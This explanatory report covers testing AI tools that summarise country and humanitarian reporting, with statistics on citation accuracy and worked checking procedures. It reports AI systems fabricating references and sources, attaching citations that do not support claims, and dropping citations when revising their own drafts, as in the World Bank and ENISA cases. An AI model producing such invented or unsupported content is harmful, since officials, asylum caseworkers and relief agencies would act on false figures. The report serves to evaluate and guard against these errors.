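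To assess quality, reviewers checked a "dip-sample", a small selection of decisions from each group. A similar proportion passed in both groups, but the evaluation does not give the number checked. If reviewers checked 50 decisions from each group and passed 90 per cent of those made without the tool, the margin of error on the difference would be about 12 percentage points. A fall from 90 to 80 per cent could then look like ordinary variation. The pass rate is also a coarse measure, because a decision can pass even though the summary left out something important.

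Interviewees said the summaries had not influenced their decisions. That is weak evidence against automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking, because people may not notice the bias in themselves. Some interviewees also said they saved little time because the summaries gave no references to the transcript. The designers had left these out to keep the pilot technically simple.

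Both tools are now in use and are the subject of a legal dispute. In a second answer, also titled *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), the minister said that experts were still testing the search tool and that staff could report errors to a dedicated inbox. The testing could produce a real error rate, but the government has not published one. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (ICO, 2026), Britain's information regulator allowed the ministry to withhold information that a member of the public had requested about the evaluation.

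### The K4DD pilot

K4DD, the research programme on development and diplomacy, writes rapid evidence reviews for the British foreign ministry, which commissioned a pilot of AI tools at the programme. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes how ten researchers tried three tools on 19 outputs between October 2024 and April 2025, though the programme's own summary, *AI and Rapid Evidence Reviews* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026), gives March as the end date. Fifteen of the outputs were rapid evidence reviews, each based on six days of desk research. The tools were a general chat assistant, a research assistant for academic papers and a program for systematic reviews.

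For each output, the researcher filled in a form about the tool, and the team coded each comment as positive, mixed or negative. The ten researchers also rated the tools from 1 to 5 in three polls.

| | Positive | Mixed | Negative | Average rating, first poll | Average rating, last poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | 33% | 44% | 22% | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Quality | 22% | 50% | 28% | 2.5 | 2.9 |
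| Speed | 44% | 50% | 6% | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The researchers liked the tools' speed more than their quality, and found it not easy but possible to trace where information came from. They rated the tools "ideal" for 4 of the 19 outputs, "tolerable" for 1, "superficial" for 11 and of "no use" for 3. Avis and colleagues count 19 comments, but the percentages in the table fit 18 per row. With either number, one comment changes a result by more than five percentage points.

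These judgements cannot be converted into an error rate. A "mixed" comment on verifiability could come from someone who found an invented reference or from someone who found every reference but had to search for it. Nobody counted false statements or missing facts, and no second team produced the same 19 outputs without AI. Avis and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the influence of personal attitudes.

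Two of the pilot's rules further limit its value as a test of synthesis. Researchers were not allowed to upload documents to the tools or use AI to write text for the reviews. They mostly used AI to get to know a subject, clarify the question and search for literature, so the pilot is better evidence about using AI to start a review than about using it to condense 30 reports into two pages.

The tools are also out of date. The chat assistant used models such as GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Avis and colleagues cite an example of how quickly test results go out of date. Haman and Školník tested ChatGPT in 2023, found that two thirds of the papers it listed did not exist, and advised researchers not to use it. Two years later they repeated the test with ChatGPT's Deep Research feature and strongly recommended it.

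### Newer tests of research agents

Research agents such as Deep Research plan their own searches, read what they find and write long reports with citations. Several recent studies test these agents on tasks that resemble country reporting more closely than short factual questions do.

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents for omissions by checking their reports on 144 research requests against hidden lists of expected content built from Wikipedia. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 5, scored 57 per cent on a measure that combines how many parts of a subject a report covers and how deeply. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48 per cent. The lists averaged about 300 items per request, the requests deliberately did not name those items, and partial coverage counted as none, so a score of 57 per cent does not mean that the reports lacked 43 per cent of what a reader needed. A good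 human report would probably also fall well short of 100. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a long, well-cited report is complete.

Asthana and colleagues had former consultants mark three agents on 70 business tasks. An acceptable answer had to pass at least 80 per cent of a set of factual checks, average at least 2.5 out of 3 across five criteria, and score above zero on each criterion. OpenAI's o3 agent passed on 11 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 9 each. The tasks contained traps, so these rates are a poor forecast for ordinary work, and newer models have appeared since. The pass rule is still worth adopting, because it prevents good formatting from making up for invented data.

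In the test closest to political reporting, Liu and colleagues asked ten people with experience of investigative reporting to compare AI-written conflict analyses with ACLED's own. They preferred the researchers' system to the expert article in 47.5 per cent of comparisons, and OpenAI's agent to it in 30 per cent. But they had read the expert article first, knowing it was the expert one, and the rating form covered qualities such as originality and public interest, on which an analysis can do well even if its death toll is wrong.

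Results for one agent do not carry over to another. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) gives Google's agent 33 points for citation quality, OpenAI's 64 and Anthropic's 67. These scores deserve some suspicion because they were generated automatically and published by a competitor, but the gap is large enough that a buyer should test the exact product staff will use. It also helps to keep the agent's intermediate notes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces 85 per cent of the errors in one system's reports to the main agent, which coordinates the others. Better searching alone would probably not have fixed most of those errors.

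### A worked test plan

Suppose a foreign ministry wants a tool to condense a week of reporting into a two-page country brief. It might accept the tool only if fewer than 10 per cent of its unchecked briefs contain a serious error. This limit is a policy choice, and it could be looser for background reading and much stricter for a document used to decide asylum claims.

Testing more briefs gives a more precise estimate of the tool's error rate. In each row below, the tool failed on 5 per cent of the briefs tested. The fourth column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true error rates compatible with that result. The last column gives the most failures the ministry could accept if the whole interval must be below 10 per cent.

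| Briefs tested | Failed | Observed error rate | Range for the true rate | Most failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 5% | 0.1–25% | Cannot pass |
| 60 | 3 | 5% | 1–14% | 1 |
| 120 | 6 | 5% | 2–11% | 5 |
| 400 | 20 | 5% | 3–8% | 28 |

Twenty briefs are too few to test a tool, even if all of them are perfect. With 120, the ministry would accept the tool if no more than five briefs failed. A tool with a true failure rate of 10 per cent would pass less than 2 per cent of the time. The test would also reject some good tools. One with a true failure rate of 3 per cent would pass about 85 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 5 per cent only 44 per cent.

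These calculations assume that the cases are independent and resemble future work. A hundred and twenty briefs on Sudan would mostly show how well the tool handles Sudan, so the ministry should draw cases from many countries, periods and source languages. It should also check how the failures are distributed by language. If all five failures came from the ten Burmese-language cases, the tool would pass overall but still be unsuitable for Myanmar.

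The work could then go as follows:

1. Country specialists choose 120 past cases and write down the essential facts for each from the original sources. A colleague checks the lists. They prepare another 20 cases with traps and score them separately.
2. The tool writes each brief from the documents that were available at the time.
3. Reviewers grade these briefs and the ones that staff wrote at the time without AI, with the labels removed. People should do the grading, since automatic scores can fail badly: one model that Liu and colleagues tried as a judge gave almost every answer 7 out of 10.
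4. Ordinary staff, working under normal deadlines, check and correct the tool's drafts. The ministry records drafting, checking and correction time, and counts the serious errors that remain.
5. Some staff write new briefs unaided, so that the ministry has a comparable time for the whole job.

The fourth step shows how many serious errors would reach a decision-maker. If 5 per cent of drafts contain a serious error and staff catch half of them, 2.5 per cent of finished briefs will still contain one. The ministry can compare that figure with the error rate in its archived staff briefs, which had also been reviewed. If only 1 per cent of those contained a serious error, passing the 10 per cent test would be a poor reason to switch.

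Grading both sets at an hour per brief would take one person 240 hours, or more than six weeks. A small agency could share the work with others that use the same product, or test 60 briefs and allow one failure. Many good tools would fail that shorter test, but it would protect equally well against bad ones.

A pass applies only to the version tested. The ministry should rerun the test cases whenever the supplier changes the model, or its own staff change the instructions or the document collection. It should compare the old and new versions case by case and add some recent cases that nobody has used to adjust the tool. The State Department's change of model would have called for such a retest. *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a campaign briefing by Alsherif and Deen (2026), says that both Home Office tools use GPT-4o. When the Home Office replaces that model, it will need to retest the tools, because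 the results of the 2024 pilots will no longer apply to the versions its caseworkers use.

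## Checking that sources exist and support the text

A tool that passes such a test will still produce some faulty briefs, and the pass rate does not show which ones. Someone has to check the brief itself, mostly by comparing its claims with its sources.

### The procedure

The paragraph below could come from an AI synthesis about a flood. The place, the documents and the figures are all invented.

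> Floods in the first week of August displaced 14,200 people in Orsa district, according to the national disaster agency's update of 9 August. The Red Crescent found in its Rapid Water Assessment of 12 August that two thirds of the district's wells are contaminated. The road to the district capital is closed, according to a UN logistics bulletin of 11 August and an update of 12 August by the charity Relief North.

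The checker starts by splitting the text into single claims that could each be true or false independently. The opening sentence contains two: floods struck Orsa in the first week of August, and they displaced 14,200 people. Someone who judges the sentence as a whole may approve it just because the source mentions the district, the flood and the number 14,200. Qualifiers such as "most" or "preliminary" stay with the claim they qualify.

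Next, the checker opens every cited source. If a link fails, the page may only have moved, so the checker searches the publisher's site for the title and then looks for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, classed a dead link as invented if the archive had no copy. They acknowledge that the archive is incomplete, which probably matters more for a local radio station in Darfur than for a large newspaper. A missing copy doesn't prove that a source was invented, so the checker asks the publisher.

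It helps to record "not found" and "not checked" as different results, as *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) does in an audit of academic references. A source behind a paywall, or on a site that is temporarily down, is "not checked".

The checker then confirms the author, title and date on the document itself. İlter found nine "chimeric" references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One had the correct identifier for a real paper on language models but an invented author list and an altered title, so anyone who tested only the identifier would have found a real paper and missed the errors.

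Finding the passage that supports the claim is the most time-consuming step, but it is necessary because a document can be on the right subject without supporting the claim. The checker should also read the surrounding text for caveats. Figures need further checks, which the next section covers.

Last, the checker follows each source's attributions back to whoever gathered the information. Two sources that lead back to the same count or phone call are one source. If a document gives no attribution, the checker can ask the issuer or record the origin as unknown.

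| Claim | Cited source | What the checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| Floods struck Orsa in the first week of August | Disaster agency | Supported |
| They displaced 14,200 people | Disaster agency | Unsupported claim: the agency counted 14,200 people "affected", of whom 3,900 had left their homes |
| Two thirds of the wells are contaminated | Red Crescent | Fabrication: the Red Crescent confirms that it made no such assessment |
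| The road to the district capital is closed | UN bulletin and Relief North | Supported, but by one source: Relief North cites the UN bulletin, which cites a call to the governor's office on 10 August |

The checker can correct the displacement figure and attribute the road closure to the governor's office, with the date of the call. The sentence about the wells has to be deleted, but nobody has established that the water is safe, so the author should look for real information about it before leaving the subject out.

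### Citation precision and recall

Researchers condense results like these into two measures:

Citation recall = S ÷ N

Citation precision = U ÷ C

N is the number of claims, and S is the number of claims that their cited sources fully support. C is the number of citations, and U is the number of useful citations. *Wyvern* (2026), which describes a system for writing reports with AI, gives the usual rule for "useful". A citation is useful if the sources cited for the claim together support it, and if the citation's own source either supports the claim alone or is needed because the other sources don't support it by themselves.

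Two of the four claims in the invented paragraph are supported, so its recall is 50 per cent. Counting a citation once for each claim it accompanies gives five citations. Three of these are useful, so precision is 60 per cent.

Neither measure detects circular reporting. Without the Relief North update, recall would still be 50 per cent but precision would fall to two out of four, so adding a source that merely repeats another raises precision. The measures also do not account for anything the text leaves out.

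Scores from different studies may not be comparable either. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that some statements need no citation, and that the usual definition of precision can penalise an answer for citing more sources than it needs. The paper revises the definition to allow the extra citations.

### The ISI Foundation system

Decostanzi and two colleagues at the ISI Foundation, a research institute in Turin, applied these measures to the humanitarian reporting system described earlier. Its 1,117 documents came from a collection that draws on 142 websites, and about 40 per cent of that collection comes from ReliefWeb. Each of the 13 events covers one week in one country.

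The system groups the paragraphs, writes questions and answers them with citations, then tries to repair wrong citations. For each claim, it looks for the retrieved document that matches best, giving 80 per cent of the weight to shared words. This can select a document that is on the right subject but contradicts the claim, because "the road is closed" and "the road is no longer closed" share most of their words. GPT-4o then condenses the answers into summaries by topic and by UN development goal, with instructions to keep the citations. A separate step writes an executive summary from the grouped paragraphs.

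For the evaluation, annotators took ten answers from each event and marked 983 claims and 1,146 citations.

| | Full support | Partial support | No support (the remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (precision) | 76.3% | 5.9% | 17.8% |
| Claims (recall) | 76.4% | 5.9% | 17.7% |

Elsewhere, Decostanzi and colleagues put the share of claims with no support at 13.4 per cent, which does not match the table. Depending on which figure is right, between 131 and 174 claims had no support, an average of at least one for each of the 130 answers.

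Some of the failures are more serious than others. In a manual analysis, 5.1 per cent of citations were wrong and 4.5 per cent supported the claim only by inference. Another 4.3 per cent were unnecessary, which wastes a checker's time but is unlikely to mislead anyone. The worst failure, invented content, accounted for 3 per cent of citations, or about one for every four answers.

Decostanzi and colleagues conclude that language models "can autonomously generate accurate, verifiable, and interpretable humanitarian situation reports". "Verifiable" is reasonable, because every citation comes with the original paragraph and a link. But each answer contains about one unsupported claim that a person would have to remove, so the results don't show that the system is accurate when it works autonomously. The annotators also judged only whether passages supported the claims, not whether the passages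 were true. They scored the answers, but nobody scored the citations in the executive summary, where many readers will start.

The five humanitarian experts who compared this system with two others rated none of them highly for reliability. Decostanzi and colleagues warn that one unsupported citation can undermine trust in a report. Their system is useful for producing a draft that staff can check quickly.

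### Citation accuracy in research agents

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) found that citations fully supported only 51.5 per cent of AI search engines' statements. Research agents in 2026 are better at finding real pages on the right subject, but many of the details they report still do not match those pages.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent led to relevant pages. Yet the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the facts attributed to them. Accuracy also fell when two of the models could make more tool calls, such as web searches:

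| Maximum tool calls | Facts supported, GPT-5.4 | Facts supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

These results may be too harsh. An AI judge marked the facts and failed any it was uncertain about. The software also assigned a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover. Stronger models have since replaced both models in the table. But the decline with more searching is hard to explain by strict marking alone, and it suggests that a brief with a very long source list needs extra checking.

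One reason for the decline may be that agents lose track of which information came from which source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* compares passing notes between agents to a game of telephone. In the AI-Q system, 4 per cent of short extracts from single documents were faulty, compared with 62 per cent of summaries that combined several search results. Telling the main agent to avoid uncited information and giving it source extracts instead of another agent's notes raised citation recall by 5 per cent.

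The share of links that lead nowhere is smaller and easier to reduce. Rao and colleagues found that 3 to 13 per cent of the web addresses cited by ten models and agents had probably never existed. In a separate test, three models could use a link checker and correct themselves, and fewer than 1 per cent of their final links were confirmed as broken. A working link can still lead to a source that doesn't support the text. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test on biomedical questions, DeepSeek-V4 cited real papers 3,342 times. An AI judge that read the papers' titles and abstracts found full support in 41 per cent of cases, partial support in 46 per cent and none in 13 per cent. A second judge found no support in 8 per cent.

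Citations can also get worse when an agent revises its own report. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) reports that revisions by OpenAI's agent contained on average seven fewer supported claims and 11 fewer citations than the first draft. After a round of self-criticism, 68 per cent of the reports by another agent, Sonar, had no citations. If staff ask a tool to shorten or reformat a checked brief, they need to check the claims against the citations again.

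### What automatic checkers miss

Software can also do some of the checking. The simplest tools look up references in databases to see whether they exist. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five such tools on 104 academic references, 33 of which were known to be faulty.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
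| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference, but it also flagged half of the good ones. Tools like it would probably raise even more false alarms on country reporting, because they mainly search scholarly databases, which rarely list displacement alerts or ministry circulars.

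Software that garbled references while reading them from PDF files badly distorted the first version of İlter's audit. That version, from January 2026, reported that 17 per cent of citations in 50 survey papers led to nothing. İlter corrected it in November, finding that only 13 of 9,012 checkable references, or 0.14 per cent, were fabricated. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine chimeric references, and İlter identified the others by reading the entries.

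Some software attempts the harder task of judging whether a source supports a claim. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares five of these checkers on the same AI-written answers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3 to about 18 per cent, depending on the checker. Tests against human labels help explain the gap. The most lenient checker caught 54 per cent of unsupported citations, while the strictest caught 97 per cent but also rejected three quarters of the supported ones. A supplier's claim that "only 3 per cent of citations are unsupported" therefore means little unless the supplier names the checker.

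Such software is weakest where a source is on the right subject but does not support the claim. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real legal citations and changed either the case or only the page. Models caught 93 to 100 per cent of the citations to an unrelated case, but just 37 to 61 per cent of the wrong pages in court opinions. Even with extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 missed 40 per cent of the wrong pages. Human annotators agreed with Verma's labels only 84 to 88 per cent of the time, so a few of the altered citations may have been acceptable, but too few to explain the result.

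Models that catch more errors often raise more false alarms. Suppose 100 citations include five that point to the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured on court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about two of the five and wrongly flag four good citations. GPT-4o would catch three and wrongly flag 33.

Checkers that split the text into claims themselves can also lose some of those claims. *GANDR* (2026) describes a legal tool that found 87.5 per cent of the claims that two law-trained annotators considered doubtful, and 80 per cent of its flags were justified. But the annotators saw only the claims that the tool had extracted, so neither they nor the tool would have judged any claim it dropped while splitting a sentence.

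An agency can limit how many errors a checker misses by setting the checker's threshold on examples that people have already labelled. Goo and colleagues use this method. Suppose staff have found 99 unsupported citations in past briefs, and the checker scores each on how well the source seems to support the claim. Staff sort the scores from lowest to highest and flag any new citation that scores no higher than the 90th. A new unsupported citation's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions relative to those 99, so the rule has at least a 90 per cent chance of catching it.

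This guarantee holds only if new errors resemble the labelled ones, so labels from scientific papers would not work for situation reports. It also does not limit false alarms. None of these checkers traces a claim back to its original source, so people still have to look for circular reporting. A later section discusses which claims people should check when they cannot check them all.

### Faulty references in published reports

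In March 2025, the World Bank published *Nourishing Tomorrow*, a report on how food systems contribute to rising obesity in South Asia. Three of its four authors were Bank employees. The report stayed online until December, when Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research, asked about its references. The website recounts this in *World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references*.

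Muhammad Azam, of Government College University Lahore, had studied how much sports science research in Pakistan appears in predatory journals, which charge authors but do little or no real review. A member of a WhatsApp group for researchers in that field mentioned that the World Bank report cited publications Azam knew to be suspect. Azam looked more closely and found several "problematic entries".

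Retraction Watch then checked 148 references to academic articles and found that 14 of the articles did not exist. It also checked 32 of the 218 references to reports, policy documents and news articles, and could not find or verify at least 14. After Retraction Watch sent the Bank its evidence, the Bank removed the report for review and promised to republish it with a note describing any corrections. People had downloaded the report 133 times by then. The Bank's website now lists it as withdrawn.

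Nobody has established where the false references came from. The authors did not respond directly to Retraction Watch's questions, and the Bank's spokesperson did not answer a question about how the Bank reviews reports. Retraction Watch notes that fake references are common in AI-generated text, so AI is a plausible cause. But authors can also copy a bad reference from someone else's paper.

The review missed errors that a title search would have caught. At two minutes each, searching for 148 articles takes about five hours. The 32 other references are more relevant to country assessments, which rely heavily on reports and news. Of these, 44 per cent failed the check, compared with 9 per cent of the articles. That rate may not apply to all 218, because Retraction Watch does not explain how it chose the 32. Some of the missing documents may also be real but no longer online.

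ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had a similar problem with two threat reports from October and November 2025. Researchers at Germany's Westfälische Hochschule found that 26 of 492 footnotes in one report were wrong, according to heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which draws on Der Spiegel. One dead link, supposedly to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacker group, contained the name APT29, although Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard. Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers, said "all it would have taken was one click" to notice the dead links.

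ENISA acknowledged "deficiencies", blamed human error and said AI had been allowed to make "minor editorial revisions". Scroll describes this as an admission that the reports were full of AI-hallucinated sources, but the agency's quoted words don't go that far. The Microsoft link is good evidence of an invented address, but the other faulty footnotes may have had various causes. If AI did alter links during a late edit, a reference check before that edit would have missed the changes.

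The consultancy Deloitte delivered a $1.2 million, 526-page health care report to the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador that contained fake citations, which iAfrica attributes to generative AI. Outsiders revealed the errors after publication, as they did with the World Bank and ENISA. Deloitte corrected the citations and reissued the report.

### Records and corrections

A checker's work is easiest to reuse if it goes into a source log with one row per claim. Each row gives the source's issuer, title, date and link, the supporting passage, the original source, the result of the check and the checker's name. It should also link to a saved copy, because web pages change. An editor can then compare a revised brief with the log instead of starting again. If a publisher withdraws a source, staff can search the log for every document that relied on it.

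Disclosure of AI use explains how a text was produced, which is separate from whether its sources exist and support it. For example, the annex on AI tools in UNFPA's humanitarian evaluation also explains how the team kept its use of them ethical and responsible. The team followed principles from the UN Evaluation Group (UNEG), a network of UN evaluation offices. UNEG (2025) approved them at its annual meeting as a reference document, which presents five ethical principles and the case for more comprehensive guidance. The principles cover evaluations, so an office that writes situation reports would have to adopt similar ones itself. Even a good annex does not show which sentences AI drafted or whether someone checked a particular footnote.

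Clients can require disclosure in the contract. After the Deloitte case, according to Scroll, the government changed its tender terms so that bidders must disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning". It also reserved the right to assess AI-related risks before or after awarding a contract. Bidders may later use AI in ways they did not intend, so a client should also require an updated statement on delivery. The contract should also require the contractor to supply the source log and correct errors at its own expense.

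When a report is corrected or withdrawn, people who have already used it also need to be told. ENISA issued a revised version that fixed some of the links, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, but people who had saved the original would not have received it automatically. The World Bank's count of 133 downloads does not identify the readers or include people who learned of the findings elsewhere. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, for instance, cited *Nourishing Tomorrow* in reporting that the rate of overweight and obesity in Bangladesh rose from 7 to 27.5 per cent between 2000 and 2022. The figures may well be correct, but the newspaper's readers would not learn of the withdrawal from the article unless a note was added.

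A publisher should keep the report's page online with a notice that gives the date, the reason and the affected claims. It should also write to everyone it knows has received or cited the report. An agency that receives the notice can use its log to find the affected briefs, look for better evidence for each claim, and tell the officials who used those briefs whether the conclusions still hold.

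## Checking figures, dates and omissions

A brief can pass every citation check and still be useless to the person who has to act on it. For example, a displacement figure may match the cited source exactly but be eight months old, count journeys instead of people, or exclude the districts that interviewers could not reach. An editor may find all the usual headings in the brief, but a relief agency still cannot work out how many tents to send or where to send them.

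### Questions for each figure

Before a number goes into a brief, the checker needs to know what it counts and how it relates to other totals. For IOM's December 2025 figure on El Fasher, the answers might look like this:

| Question | Answer for the figure of 107,294 | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| What does it count? | People, not households or journeys | Reporting movements as people |
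| Where? | People who fled El Fasher and nearby villages, most of them still in the same locality | Reading it as the number in Tawila |
| As of when? | 8 December 2025 | Presenting it as current a year later |
| Who counted, and how? | IOM, from remote interviews with informants | Treating an estimate as a headcount |
| Does it overlap with another total? | Yes, it updates IOM's earlier alerts | Adding it to the 81,817 from November |
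| Has a later figure replaced it? | The checker looks for a newer IOM figure with the same scope | Repeating an old total |

Displacement figures are easy to misread because there are two kinds. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre (IDMC), which compiles them worldwide, explains both in its *Quick guide on how to read our data*. The number of internally displaced people counts everyone living in displacement on a given date. The number of internal displacements counts every forced move during a period, so someone who flees three times in a year is counted three times.

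The number of times people are displaced in a year and the number living in displacement can move in opposite directions. IDMC's *Global Report on Internal Displacement* (2026) records 9.7 million movements of people displaced by conflict in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before. Yet the number of people living in displacement because of conflict fell from 6.2 million to 4.3 million, as the armed group M23 dismantled camps and forced people to return. An AI synthesis could report that displacement had almost doubled or that it had fallen by nearly a third, and cite the same document accurately for either claim.

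UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, calls the number of people in a place at a given time a "stock" and the number who move over a period a "flow". Its *Population estimation techniques* (2025) tells staff not to calculate one from the other because the result will be unreliable. A model makes this mistake if it adds up weekly arrivals to estimate a camp's population, because the total includes people who have since left.

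A figure can have a publication date, a date it refers to and a date when the data were last collected. IDMC's May 2026 report gives figures for the end of 2025, but the latest assessments it had were from August 2024 for Ethiopia and July 2023 for Afghanistan. Data were incomplete or outdated for 73 per cent of the countries and territories it monitored for conflict displacement. In Mozambique, the last full assessment took place in March 2025, and fighting later that year triggered more than 235,000 movements, so any year-end estimate based on the March data is probably too low. If a source gives the collection date, the brief should include it.

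Coverage affects trends as well as totals. IDMC's figure of nearly 409,000 displaced people in Mali excludes regions that were too insecure to enter. Of the 26 countries where IOM carried out assessments through its tracking system in 2024, 19 had fewer rounds in 2025, and 11 of those had none. A total may therefore fall only because interviewers visited fewer places. UNHCR asks staff to point out changes in coverage between rounds.

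### Totals that overlap

Adding two correct figures can produce a wrong total if they overlap. For example, two agencies might count displaced people in the same region on 30 June, with one finding 700,000 in the northern and central districts and the other 500,000 in the central and southern districts. If an AI synthesis cites both and gives a total of 1.2 million, it counts displaced people in the central districts twice.

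| Districts | First agency | Second agency | Each person counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 400,000 | Not covered | 400,000 |
| Central | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Southern | Not covered | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Total | 700,000 | 500,000 | 900,000 |

Both counts include the 300,000 people in the central districts. The correct total is 700,000 + 500,000 − 300,000 = 900,000, so the synthesis overstates displacement by a third. A later section shows how this error affects a budget.

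Someone who only checks the citations may well miss this error, because each source supports its own figure. But neither source contains the number 1.2 million. Any total, percentage or trend that appears in no source is the model's own calculation, and the checker should redo it. For a sum, that means listing the places, dates and groups each count covers and looking for overlaps.

If the agencies publish no breakdown by district, the true total could be anywhere from 700,000, if the larger count includes everyone in the smaller one, to 1.2 million, if nobody is in both. The brief can give that range or report the two counts separately and warn that they overlap. The midpoint, 950,000, happens to be close in this case, but the checker would have no grounds for choosing it.

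Two agencies can also count the same people when they cover different districts. A family that one agency counts in the north in May may have moved south by July, when another agency counts there. The checker therefore has to compare the dates of the counts as well as the districts.

In 2018, OCHA and IOM each kept a dataset of disaster damage in Afghanistan. OCHA's covered 24 of the country's 34 provinces and IOM's covered 26, with 23 provinces in both. For floods that May, OCHA's data on destroyed houses implied 24,589 displaced people, while IOM's data on people in host families, open spaces and informal settlements suggested 44,884. IDMC's *Data triangulation* (2019) describes how its analysts compared the datasets' definitions and coverage, consulted media reports and arrived at 46,380. Adding the two figures would have given 69,473, which is about 50 per cent too high.

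Using only the most detailed source instead can produce an undercount. In Ethiopia the same year, IDMC counted about 1.5 million new displacements from IOM's regular site reports alone. The reports covered nine of the 11 regions and could miss short stays between reporting rounds. When IDMC used 16 sources and checked for double counting, the figure rose to 2.9 million.

A total can be added correctly but described as counting the wrong thing. Cyclone Dikeledi triggered 167,000 displacements in Mozambique in January 2025, and Cyclone Jude triggered another 493,000 in March. Together they triggered 660,000 displacements, but "660,000 people" would be too high because, as IDMC notes, the cyclones hit many of the same people.

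### Figures that later ones replace

During a long crisis, a model may receive dozens of updates to the same total. It needs to use the latest figure, but it may use an older one even when the latest is in its input.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave models a history in which a value changed repeatedly, then asked for the current one. In simple versions, GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly, even with 256 old values in the text. On warehouse and software logs written for the study, each with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when they saw only the final state. Newer models have since replaced both, and tracking parcels between warehouse slots is harder than reading a series of dated alerts, so these rates don't predict how models will do on situation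 reports. Still, they are a good reason to give the model a clean table of current figures instead of the whole history.

Repeating an old value makes outdated answers more likely. When an old value was mentioned again shortly before the question, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, gave outdated answers in at least three quarters of the dialogues. When Guo and colleagues labelled the repeated value as historical, the rate fell to about a quarter. News coverage often repeats old figures. For example, the February 2026 photo caption with November's figure of 89,000 for El Fasher would put an old number in a recent document.

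*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that an obsolete statement harms a model's answers more than an unrelated statement of the same length. It recommends marking superseded facts as inactive while keeping a record of their sources. A country team could do this with a register of key figures that lists each figure's unit, area, reference date and any replacement. Staff should sort the register by reference date, because a document published later may contain older data.

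A newer figure replaces an older one only if both measure the same thing. IDMC reports at least 127,000 displacements from the capture of El Fasher. It counts movements, which can include several by the same person, so its figure is not necessarily an update of IOM's 107,294. The brief should keep the two figures separate unless someone at IDMC or IOM can explain the difference.

### AI reports that look complete

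The checks above apply to figures that a draft contains. Sachin Kumar's October 2026 study, *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, measures how many figures are missing. It compares 121 professional situation reports with 261 AI-written ones on the same five disasters. Two DeepSeek models wrote the AI reports from English-language tweets, up to 400 per day. Each model wrote some reports from a general prompt and others from a prompt that listed the information a report should contain.

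That list, or schema, came from practice. A model labelled the types of information in 56 professional reports on Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019. Software grouped the labels, and Kumar merged the 25 most widespread groups into 15 items:

- report date and other details of issue, and sources
- casualties and affected population, displacement, and damage
- health and nutrition, food, water and sanitation, shelter and household items, and education
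- needs and gaps by sector, and response by sector
- access, coordination, and funding

An AI judge then marked each item as absent (0), partial (0.5) or present (1). Completeness is the average:

C = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) ÷ m

Here, s is an item's score, and m is the number of items the judge gave a usable verdict on, normally 15. A report with ten items present, four partial and one absent scores 12 ÷ 15 = 0.80, even if its death toll is wrong.

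The judge Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the best group of AI reports on Idai an average score of 0.827 and the professional reports 0.821. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.852, 95 per cent interval −0.049 to 0.059). Three other judges scored the professional reports higher, including GPT-5.6 Luna, which gave them 0.845 and the AI reports 0.819. The judges read only the first 20,000 characters of each report, which cut off more than half of the professional reports on Idai. When Kumar had 12 long reports from three disasters judged in full, their scores rose by 0.056 on average, far more than the AI's apparent lead. The AI reports therefore covered the expected topics about as fully as the professional ones, or slightly less so.

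The figures in the AI reports were much worse. Software looked for exact matches among the numbers in these reports, the same day's official reports and all of that day's tweets in the collection.

| Disaster | Professional reports | AI reports | Official figures that the AI reports reproduced | Official figures with a match in the tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclone Idai, 2019 | 56 | 102 | 11.0% | 14.3% |
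| Hurricane Irma, 2017 | 19 | 48 | 5.4% | 14.3% |
| Hurricane Maria, 2017 | 25 | 43 | 8.9% | 19.6% |
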